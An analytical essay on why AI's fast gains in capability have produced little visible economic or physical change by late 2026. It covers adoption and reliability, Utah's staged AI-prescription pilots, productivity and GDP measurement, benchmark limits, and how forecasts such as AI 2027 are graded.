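Waymo's safety record looks good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Such crashes are rare, so the percentage is based on only a handful. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so comparing death rates would take far more driving than the study covered.

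Most of the delay in getting driverless cars came from making them safe enough to run without a driver. Once they were, people signed up faster than Waymo could serve them. This is strong evidence that a physical task can take decades to go from an impressive demonstration to a reliable product, but weaker evidence that people are slow to adopt a product that works.

### Why firms hesitate

The 1995 minivan also shows why reliability matters, because a car that steers itself 98% of the time still needs a driver. Long jobs on a computer have the same problem. If each step goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Developers therefore learn little about a product's usefulness from its average score. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the researchers who want developers to measure reliability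 separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

An unreliable system can still save time if its work is easy to check. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and AI gets it right half the time. If checking takes one hour, the average time per task falls to six hours, because every task needs the check and half also need ten hours of human work. If checking takes six hours, the average rises to eleven, and the firm would do better without AI. This is another reason AI spread early in programming, where tests can do much of the checking.

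In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (May 2026), Pethokoukis reported that Anthropic's Mythos had finished some tasks in METR's tests that take skilled people about 16 hours, but doubted that this record would by itself persuade companies to hand over control. A manager who has to answer for the result needs to know how often the system fails and how badly.

Tests before release do not always reveal this. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Failures like this give institutions reason to stay with methods they understand. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about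 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

Buying the product takes time too. A public agency typically has to get money into a budget, invite bids and check the supplier's security before its staff can use anything. Big Think names government as a possible bottleneck for progress in AI. Large public systems can go decades without replacing equipment that is widely seen as out of date. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology.

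Even a system that performs a task very well may not replace the people who do it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Narayanan points out that official projections show the profession growing for decades, and that nobody has identified a particular ability that explains this growth. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

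### How Utah grants permission in steps

In most places, only a licensed person may prescribe medicine, even if an AI could do it well. Utah passed a law in 2024 that lets a state office waive particular rules for a company for a limited time while it collects data. In January 2026, the state used this law to let an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. On 5 October, a second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which AI writes new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne.

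Nolla's patients pay $4.99 a month, describe their medical history and upload photographs of their face. The app calculates a severity score and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. The Nolla and Doctronic pilots both loosen human control in three stages. The figures for Doctronic come from Healthesystems, and those for Nolla come from KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* and Sunil.

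| What doctors do | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription before a pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review every prescription after the AI has issued it | Next 1,000 patients | Roughly the next 400 to 500 patients |
| Review a sample | 5% to 10% each month | A sample of cases |

Progress through the stages is not automatic. About three months after launch, doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the worst disagreements between the system and its supervising doctors carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses. The office did not yet have good evidence of benefits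 because it had planned to measure most of them later.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot at once. They objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board, and warned that patients who keep renewing a prescription without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and that the AI had to check each patient for side effects and drug interactions and assess whether the medicine still worked. The state also invited the board to help evaluate later proposals, and board members took part in developing the acne pilot.

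In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects to the staged design itself, warning that it leads to occasional instead of continuous human review. Statistics give this objection some force. If doctors find no serious errors in *n* cases, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. A hundred prescriptions without a serious error therefore rule out an error rate above 3%, but not one of 1%, and it would take about 30,000 to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps, though tests are not the same as treating live patients. A small first stage seems reasonable for acne creams but would not be for heart medicine.

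Utah dealt with liability through contracts and insurance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes, and that a Doctronic physician remains the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a doctor, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026).

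Nine months from renewals to new prescriptions is quick for medical regulation. But the permission covers only Nolla, for one condition in one state for one year. The company wants to add urinary infections and influenza, and the state would have to agree to each. If the first pilots go well, later approvals should be easier, because officials will have a contract to copy and some data to rely on.

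### Rules in the largest industries

The economist Eli Dourado argues that rules hold back the largest industries more than technology does. The main obstacles are land-use restrictions in housing and the difficulty of getting permission to build in energy and transport. In medicine, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from about $10,000 per patient to $500,000, and Dourado blames most of the rise on the way the industry works. Computers, the internet and smartphones removed none of these obstacles, and he expects the same of AI. He had once thought the internet would end estate agents' dominance of home sales, but they kept it.

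AI is much better suited to producing media, but media make up only about 2% of the world economy. Dourado recalls trying online video in 1998, when it showed about one frame a second, and deciding that it would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he says he would have been right to predict that online video would add little to economic growth.

This argument explains much of why streets and houses look the same. An AI system that fills in a planning application in a minute saves almost no time if the council takes a year to answer, and if everyone files more applications, the wait may get longer. But rules can change. Utah changed its rules because patients faced long waits and the state had too few doctors, and data centres have gone up quickly where officials wanted them. A technology that offers enough money or better health gives people a reason to change the law, but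 changing it still requires politics, which AI has not visibly sped up.

### How many firms use AI

Survey estimates of AI use at work in America vary widely. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025) put the share of firms that used AI at about 7%, with much higher use in information technology and professional services than in construction. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that more than half of firms had already invested in AI, though many smaller ones were only beginning. Growth between the two studies explains some of the difference, but published estimates of AI use at work already ranged from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024.

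Firm size explains part of this. Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each and one factory with 155. If only the factory uses AI, then 10% of firms use it, but that one firm employs more than three quarters of the workers. The wording also matters, since a firm that has "invested" in AI may have bought only a few subscriptions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms used AI only lightly or not at all. They completed most of their analysis in June.

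Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an August 2024 survey to estimate how much people use AI. In that survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it infrequently, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. Most doctors used AI in some form by 2024, but this included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

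*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that *AI as Normal Technology* chooses measures that make adoption look slow. The criticism has some merit, because hours of use are becoming a poor measure. A person who gives an AI agent a day's work may spend only ten minutes on the instructions, and a survey of hours would count only those ten minutes. The survey also predates most of the agents that can do this. It is still good evidence that the number of people who use AI is a weak guide to how much they use it.

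### The case for faster change

AI has reached people quickly. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its release, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 against reading much into the first two months, when most users were curious people trying something new. They pointed out that ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. The number has since grown about sixfold, so the slowdown they noticed did not last. They argue more broadly that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a billion people access to a model in a day, but those people still need time to change how they work.

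Revenue is better evidence of use, because customers rarely keep paying for something they ignore. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to its filing to investors. Few companies have grown twelvefold in a year at that size. OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year by the end of November, though *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the figure had hardly changed in two months. The two companies' combined revenue is about 0.1% of the world economy. Customers presumably get more value than they pay for, but spending on this scale is consistent with the Federal Reserve economists' finding that most firms use AI lightly.

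Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the past may be a poor guide. He expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that can join video calls, read the company's documents and use its software as a new employee would. A firm wouldn't need to redesign itself around AI, since it already knows how to use remote staff. Many companies might not bother to fit weaker systems into their work, so the economic effect could arrive rather suddenly when better ones appear.

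This would remove much of the cost of reorganisation, at least for work people already do remotely, but firms would still need to trust the AI. A new employee has references, can be dismissed or sued, and rarely makes the same mistake in a thousand places at once. New employees also take months to learn how a firm works, much of which nobody has written down. An AI worker might learn it faster, and every copy could then share it, but the firm would first have to let it watch. Factories could likewise replace a steam engine with an electric motor without any redesign, but doing so saved little.

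New firms could avoid the problem by organising themselves around AI from the start. They have no old workflows to protect, and competition would force slower firms to copy them or close. Some evidence for this comes from manufacturing, where American firms that adopted industrial AI early tended to do worse at first and better later, and young firms fared better than old ones. In software or marketing, a new firm could take customers within months. But new firms must still follow the law, and Nolla, which is exactly this kind of firm, had to ask Utah for permission to treat acne.

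The evidence supports rapid change in computer work that is easy to check and needs no licence. Programming already fits this description, and much other office work could follow within years instead of decades if AI agents become more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is more convincing for medicine, transport and construction, where mistakes injure people and officials have to approve each step. Most of these delays don't affect criminals. As Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* noted in May 2026, an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

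## What the statistics can and cannot show

By late 2026 the American economy was growing quickly, but economists could not trace much of that growth to people using AI. *Gross domestic product* (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, rose at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much GDP would grow if the pace lasted a year, so GDP rose by about 1.1% in those three months.

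Quarterly growth varies too widely for one good quarter to mean much. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) reports annual rates of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of the year. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, gives a forecast of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

Output per hour rose even faster than GDP, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Over the full year it rose 2.4%, close to the average since 1947. The productivity figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The employment figures come from Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

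| American measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, July to September, annual rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the previous quarter |
| Output per hour, July to September, annual rate | 4.9% | First estimate of 3.6% |
| Output per hour, over one year | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| Output per hour in manufacturing, over one year | −0.1% | 2.0% a year since 1987 |
| Jobs, November | 6,000 fewer | About 90,000 more expected |
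| Unemployment, November | 4.0% | 4.1% in October |

The revision from 3.6% to 4.9% amounts to about 0.3% of output per hour in a single quarter. This is larger than the total effect Acemoglu's forecast implies for AI's first two years.

### Looking for AI in the figures

Productivity growth has picked up, but AI does not explain the timing very well. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Carollo and other Federal Reserve economists conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. They still expect large and lasting effects later.

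The latest rise in productivity has other possible explanations. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credits heavy business investment in equipment and research. He also points out that many workers found better jobs after the pandemic and have stayed long enough to become good at them.

A better test is to compare industries. If using AI raises productivity, the gains should appear first where AI can do the most work. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sort American industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Information, finance, and professional and business services are highly exposed, while construction, utilities, transport and hospitality have little exposure. Productivity grows faster in the highly exposed group, but the trends in all three groups have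 been fairly steady. AI cannot have caused a lead that the exposed industries had before they used it. A widening lead would be early evidence of an effect, though it could have other causes.

The job figures are also hard to connect with AI. November's largest losses were in leisure and hospitality (31,000 jobs) and in transportation and warehousing (13,000), two industries with little exposure to AI. Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that this comes from slower hiring rather than layoffs. Slower hiring is easy to miss because people who never get a first job are not counted as dismissals.

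A few figures roughly match what the first year of widespread automation might look like. Productivity at non-financial corporations rose 5.0% over the year, and their profits per unit of output rose 18.7%. Workers received 52.7% of the value of business output, the smallest share since the series began in 1947. But profits rise for many other reasons, and a 5% productivity gain in one year is weak evidence when productivity in the business sector as a whole grew at close to its normal pace.

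### Growth from building AI

AI can add to GDP long before it makes anybody more productive. When a company builds a data centre, statisticians count the building and its computers as investment, even if nobody ever uses the models inside. Growth from using AI, rather than building it, comes later, if accountants, engineers and other workers produce more per hour.

Spending on AI is also a poor measure of American output unless imports are subtracted. If a company buys $10 billion of servers, $8 billion of which come from abroad, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $8 billion, so GDP rises by only $2 billion. Places such as Taiwan and South Korea produced the rest of the value.

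National accounts have no separate line for AI, so Soto and colleagues approximated it by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade. From the start of 2025 to early 2026, these items contributed meaningfully to growth, and software and computers contributed the most. But the net contribution varied a great deal from quarter to quarter, because much of the investment went on imports in quarters when imports rose sharply. The approximation also includes software and office computers that have nothing to do with AI.

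The International Energy Agency expected the largest technology companies to invest about $300 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase close to 1% of the American economy. If all of that increase were spent in the United States and half went to imports, it would add roughly half a percentage point to growth. The real contribution is probably smaller, since some of the money goes to other countries and some pays for higher memory chip prices rather than more chips.

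Even a very large building programme adds to growth only while spending on it is rising. If companies invested $700 billion this year and again next year, that investment would add nothing to next year's growth. Growth from using AI has no such limit, because each improvement in how people work can add to the last.

The building boom has also affected jobs and prices. Rainey reports that manufacturers, helped by AI investment, added 13,000 jobs in November and that construction firms added 8,000. Carollo and colleagues report that AI has raised the prices of memory chips and other data-centre parts, and that price rises linked to AI were large enough to push up headline inflation. More expensive electronics may therefore have been the first economic effect of AI that most Americans could notice.

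### When a service becomes cheap

Some economists think the main effects of AI will never be easy to see in the data. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence believes the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. An example with round numbers shows how this could happen.

Suppose translation makes up 2% of GDP. AI cuts its price by 90%, and people use five times as much of it. If total GDP was 100, spending on translation falls from 2 to 1 (2 × 0.1 × 5), even though people use more of it. The rest of the economy still comes to 98.

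*Real* GDP is GDP adjusted for changes in prices. How much it has grown depends on the value of all that extra translation. Statisticians weight each product by its share of spending, which here falls from 2% to about 1%, so a good approximation is:

**growth in real GDP ≈ average share × ln(growth in use) = 1.5% × ln 5 ≈ 2.4%**

Other ways of valuing the same change give very different answers.

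| How statisticians value the extra use | Change in real GDP |
|---|---|
| At the old price | 8% |
| At the new price | 0.8% |
| At a falling price, with the weights updated as it falls | 2.4% |
| They miss the fall in price and count only spending | −1% |

(American statisticians average the first two methods and update the weights every year. They would get about 2.4% if the price fell over several years, and 4.3% if it all happened in one.)

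The gradual method's 2.4% is a fairer estimate of the gain than 8%, and the difference between them should not be treated as a hidden gain. People bought the extra translations only because the price had fallen. Somebody who would never have paid $100 to translate a holiday menu may pay $10, so valuing that menu at $100 exaggerates what it is worth to them. The gradual method allows for the lower value of these extra translations.

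A tenfold fall in the price of translation therefore adds 2.4% to real GDP, or less than a quarter of a percentage point a year if the fall takes a decade. A second tenfold fall would add only 1.2%, because translation's share of spending would already have halved. This is Baumol's cost disease again, and it means that GDP can grow modestly during a large technical change without anyone having made an error.

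The last row of the table involves a plausible error. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so a fall in prices can distort the result. If statisticians missed the price cut entirely, they would record a 1% fall in GDP instead of a 2.4% rise.

Price statistics can miss an improvement when a product gets better and more expensive at the same time. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If a program costs 20% more and does twice as much, its buyers have gained, but statisticians who treated the whole price increase as inflation would record no gain.

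### Free help and work at home

GDP mostly leaves out what people do for themselves. If someone who used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return now does it with a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300, even though the return may be just as good. Much of what people ask chatbots about, such as homework, recipes and worrying symptoms, never involved a payment.

If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users got help worth $20 a month that they did not pay for, the total would be about $290 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of 1% of world output. At $100 a month, it would be a little over 1%. Nobody knows the right figure, but the average user would have to value free chatbots at many hundreds of dollars a month for the statistics to be missing a transformation of the economy.

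### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth did not pick up until about a decade later. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the same thing is happening with AI and that the delay will last five to eight years. Messer, who founded an AI company, bases this estimate on a belief that each new technology spreads faster than the last.

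In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation for such delays that they called the *productivity J-curve*. To benefit from a major new technology, firms have to retrain people, rewrite procedures and reorganise their records. This is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later. But much of it, unlike a new machine, leaves nothing that statisticians can count.

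Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. One year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Output falls to 90 units while hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%. Neither figure describes the firm well, because it spent the first year making itself 10% more productive. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

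The American manufacturers that did worse at first after adopting industrial AI are some evidence for this pattern. It is less clear how much growth a J-curve could be hiding in 2026. If the firm kept ten people on redesign every year, its measured output would always be too low, but its measured *growth* would be right. Measured growth is too low only while uncounted investment is increasing. For five percentage points of growth to go unmeasured in one year, firms across the economy would have to move roughly another 5% of all working time into reorganisation that year. This seems very unlikely, because most of them still use AI lightly or not at all.

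Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that measured gains from AI lagged behind the gains the executives perceived. The executives said the gains came mainly from innovation and stronger demand rather than from cutting costs. Better products can take a while to raise sales, so the gains may be real but not yet visible in the accounts. The executives may also be wrong, just as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong to believe that AI had made them faster.

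### What mismeasurement cannot hide

These errors are real, but statisticians made similar ones before AI. Web search, online maps and free video were already missing from GDP. The errors can explain why growth looks ordinary only if they have become much larger in the last few years.

Measurement errors would have to be huge to hide much faster growth. American businesses outside farming produced 2.6% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If their output had really grown by 10%, close to $2 trillion of goods and services would have gone uncounted in a year. That is well over ten times what customers worldwide were paying OpenAI and Anthropic. People often get more value from a product than they pay for, but it would be strange for gains this large to leave so little trace in sales, wages or hours of work.

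Mismeasurement also mostly affects services and quality, whereas the forecasts predicted many physical objects. Statisticians may misjudge the value of a better diagnosis or a free translation, but a power station is hard to overlook. Meters record electricity, builders need permits, and manufacturers report how many robots they ship. American manufacturing output was only 0.8% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. Output of durable goods, which include computers and machinery, rose 3.3%. Since the end of 2019, total manufacturing output has grown by 0.1% a year.

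These figures are also imperfect, since someone has to estimate how much better this year's machine is than last year's. But no plausible correction would make them show an industrial explosion. Unmeasured gains may partly explain why services look so ordinary in the statistics, but not why streets, homes and factories look ordinary to the people in them.

### When tests overstate ability

The puzzle comes from comparing a small change in the economy with a very large change in what AI can do. The economic change may be a little larger than it looks, and the change in AI may be smaller, at least if we count only the tasks a firm could rely on it to do.

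A high average score does not show whether a model's failures are predictable. Suppose a model answers 97% of a test's questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same 3%, it will still get 97% of the questions right on all of five tries, and users can learn which tasks to avoid. If it fails a random 3% each time, it will get only about 86% right on all five (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), and a firm will have no easy way to know in advance which answers will be wrong.

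It is also hard to tell from a single percentage how much better one model is than another. Test scores usually rank models correctly, but a rise from 90% to 95% could reflect a small improvement or a large one. METR tries to solve this with its *time horizon*, which is measured in hours. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

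This measure has become less reliable because the models have improved so much. In March, Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model can do nearly everything in a test, the test shows only that its limit is higher, so tests can understate ability too. In January Cotra had expected the best models to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that forecast already seemed much too low.

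The estimates also depend on the human baseline. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the normal difference between one person and another could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, which matters a lot to a manager choosing a model today but has very little effect on a forecast for 2030.

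In November METR published new tests with longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check but remained weaker on those that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another the models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Judgement is also harder to measure, because an expert has to read each answer and experts disagree. An average over automatically marked tasks will leave out much of what the models do badly.

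Figures from inside the AI companies show the widest gap between AI's performance on tests and at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI with projections of METR's time-horizon measure. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

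Part of this gap may come from the comparison. Naam's projections convert scores on another index into hours, and staff at an AI company may give AI a different mix of tasks from the ones in a test. But an error in the conversion would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33. The companies' own projects are full of unclear instructions and old code, and their staff are among the most skilled users of AI. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, useful ability at work would trail the test results by about 20 months if the gap stayed the same size. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October, and if that continues, the delay will grow as well.

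## Whether the unchanged world counts against the forecasts

An ordinary-looking street in December 2026 counts against a forecast only if the forecast implied that the street would have changed by now. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence within days, with something like molecular manufacturing soon afterwards. If today's AI is roughly human-level, that forecast implies that factories and laboratories should already look very strange.

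Other forecasters expect physical change to follow the automation of AI research. In *AI 2027*, robot factories spread from 2028, so a pedestrian at the end of 2026 would notice little except more data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, as does the economist Bryan Caplan, who compares it to electricity and the internet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Their view also implies that the streets of 2026 should look much as they did before.

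### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. It multiplies the starting probability of each view by the chance of the observation if that view is right, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers here are only illustrative. Each view starts at one third, and the observation is that the physical world has changed little by December 2026.

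| View | Chance of little physical change by now | One third × that chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden leap after human-level AI | 0.10 | 0.033 | 5% |
| Physical change after automated AI research | 0.95 | 0.317 | 47% |
| Decades of diffusion | 0.99 | 0.330 | 49% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The probability of a sudden leap falls from one in three to one in twenty. But the observation barely helps decide between expecting an intelligence explosion next year and expecting decades of diffusion, because the two views give it probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, which differ by a factor of only 1.04. It would take about 17 independent observations of that strength to make one view twice as likely as the other.

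The result also depends on starting beliefs. Somebody who began 80% sure of a sudden leap, and split the rest equally among the alternatives, would still give it a 29% chance, while somebody who began at 5% would now give it about half of 1%. This may be why arguments about AI change so few minds. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), technologists and economists stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about the world rather than about AI.

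### Whether the forecasts can fail

The 0.10 in the table is based on the assumption that human-level AI has already arrived. Anyone who denies that it has can say that the leap was not due yet, and that an ordinary world was about 95% likely on their view too. Each of the three views then keeps a probability of about a third, and the unchanged world is almost no evidence for or against any of them.

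Critics can fairly object that a forecast cannot fail if its supporters redefine the trigger whenever AI passes another test. "Human-level" is especially easy to redefine. Twenty years ago, many people would have called an AI that settles famous conjectures human-level, but hardly anyone uses that definition now.

The best reply is that some forecasters published their milestones in advance. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, which introduced *AI 2027*, forecast the complete automation of coding for early 2027 and the intelligence explosion for late 2027. By the group's definition, an *Automated Coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by a similar test for research.

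These definitions are much clearer than "human-level", but they are hard to check from outside. A company is unlikely to dismiss all its engineers as a test, so someone will have to judge what it would have preferred.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast dates have also moved a good deal, mostly for reasons the group has explained. He usually expects the milestones sooner than the other authors do.

| When | Kokotajlo's forecast |
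|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automated in early 2027 in the *AI 2027* story, with a median somewhat later |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 (median) |
| November 2026 | SAR slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

One of the changes in April shows how a milestone's forecast date can get closer without AI improving. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had expected an Automated Coder to need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered this estimate to one year, while the definition of an Automated Coder stayed the same. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

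Some of the forecasts also cover such a wide range of dates that they are hard to prove wrong. In August Eli Lifland gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. That range honestly reflects his uncertainty, but checking it could take until 2070. The *AI 2027* dates are a much better test because they are months away.

### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. Overall, progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. At that pace, a year in the scenario takes about 16 months.

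The results for individual predictions varied widely:

- **Coding tests.** The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- **Time horizons.** These grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
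- **Money.** OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- **AI's help with research.** This was behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice. This is a good record for a detailed story about a fast-moving technology. But the authors graded their own predictions, and the average depends on how they combined the results. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75% in February instead of about 65%, though they considered that a worse measure.

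The grading also has little bearing on the forecasts about the physical world. It covers test scores, company finances and computing, because almost everything else in the story happens later. It shows that the authors understood the AI industry well, but not whether they are right about how quickly robots will build factories.

If progress stayed at 65% of the story's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they shifted those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

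### How the forecasters set their dates

METR's time horizons were the original basis for the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they added a method based on *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. If the gain above 1 grows exponentially, the wait is:

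**months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would move the date to September 2027, while the top result from METR's experiment, 1.2, would move it to May 2029.

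On 10 November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The change was especially large for Lifland, who three months earlier had put the median for an Automated Coder alone at January 2030. Kokotajlo wrote of feeling fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

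The main reason was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). In *AI 2027*, AI does not speed up progress that much until about five months later. METR also considered an overall speedup of 1.3-fold plausible, in which case AI's contribution would be only 1.2-fold.

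Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | Relies on a short period of fast progress |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate the help |
| Extend the share of research that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 | Relies on one company's own figures |
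| Extend the extra help from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 | Assumes the software feedback loop sustains itself |
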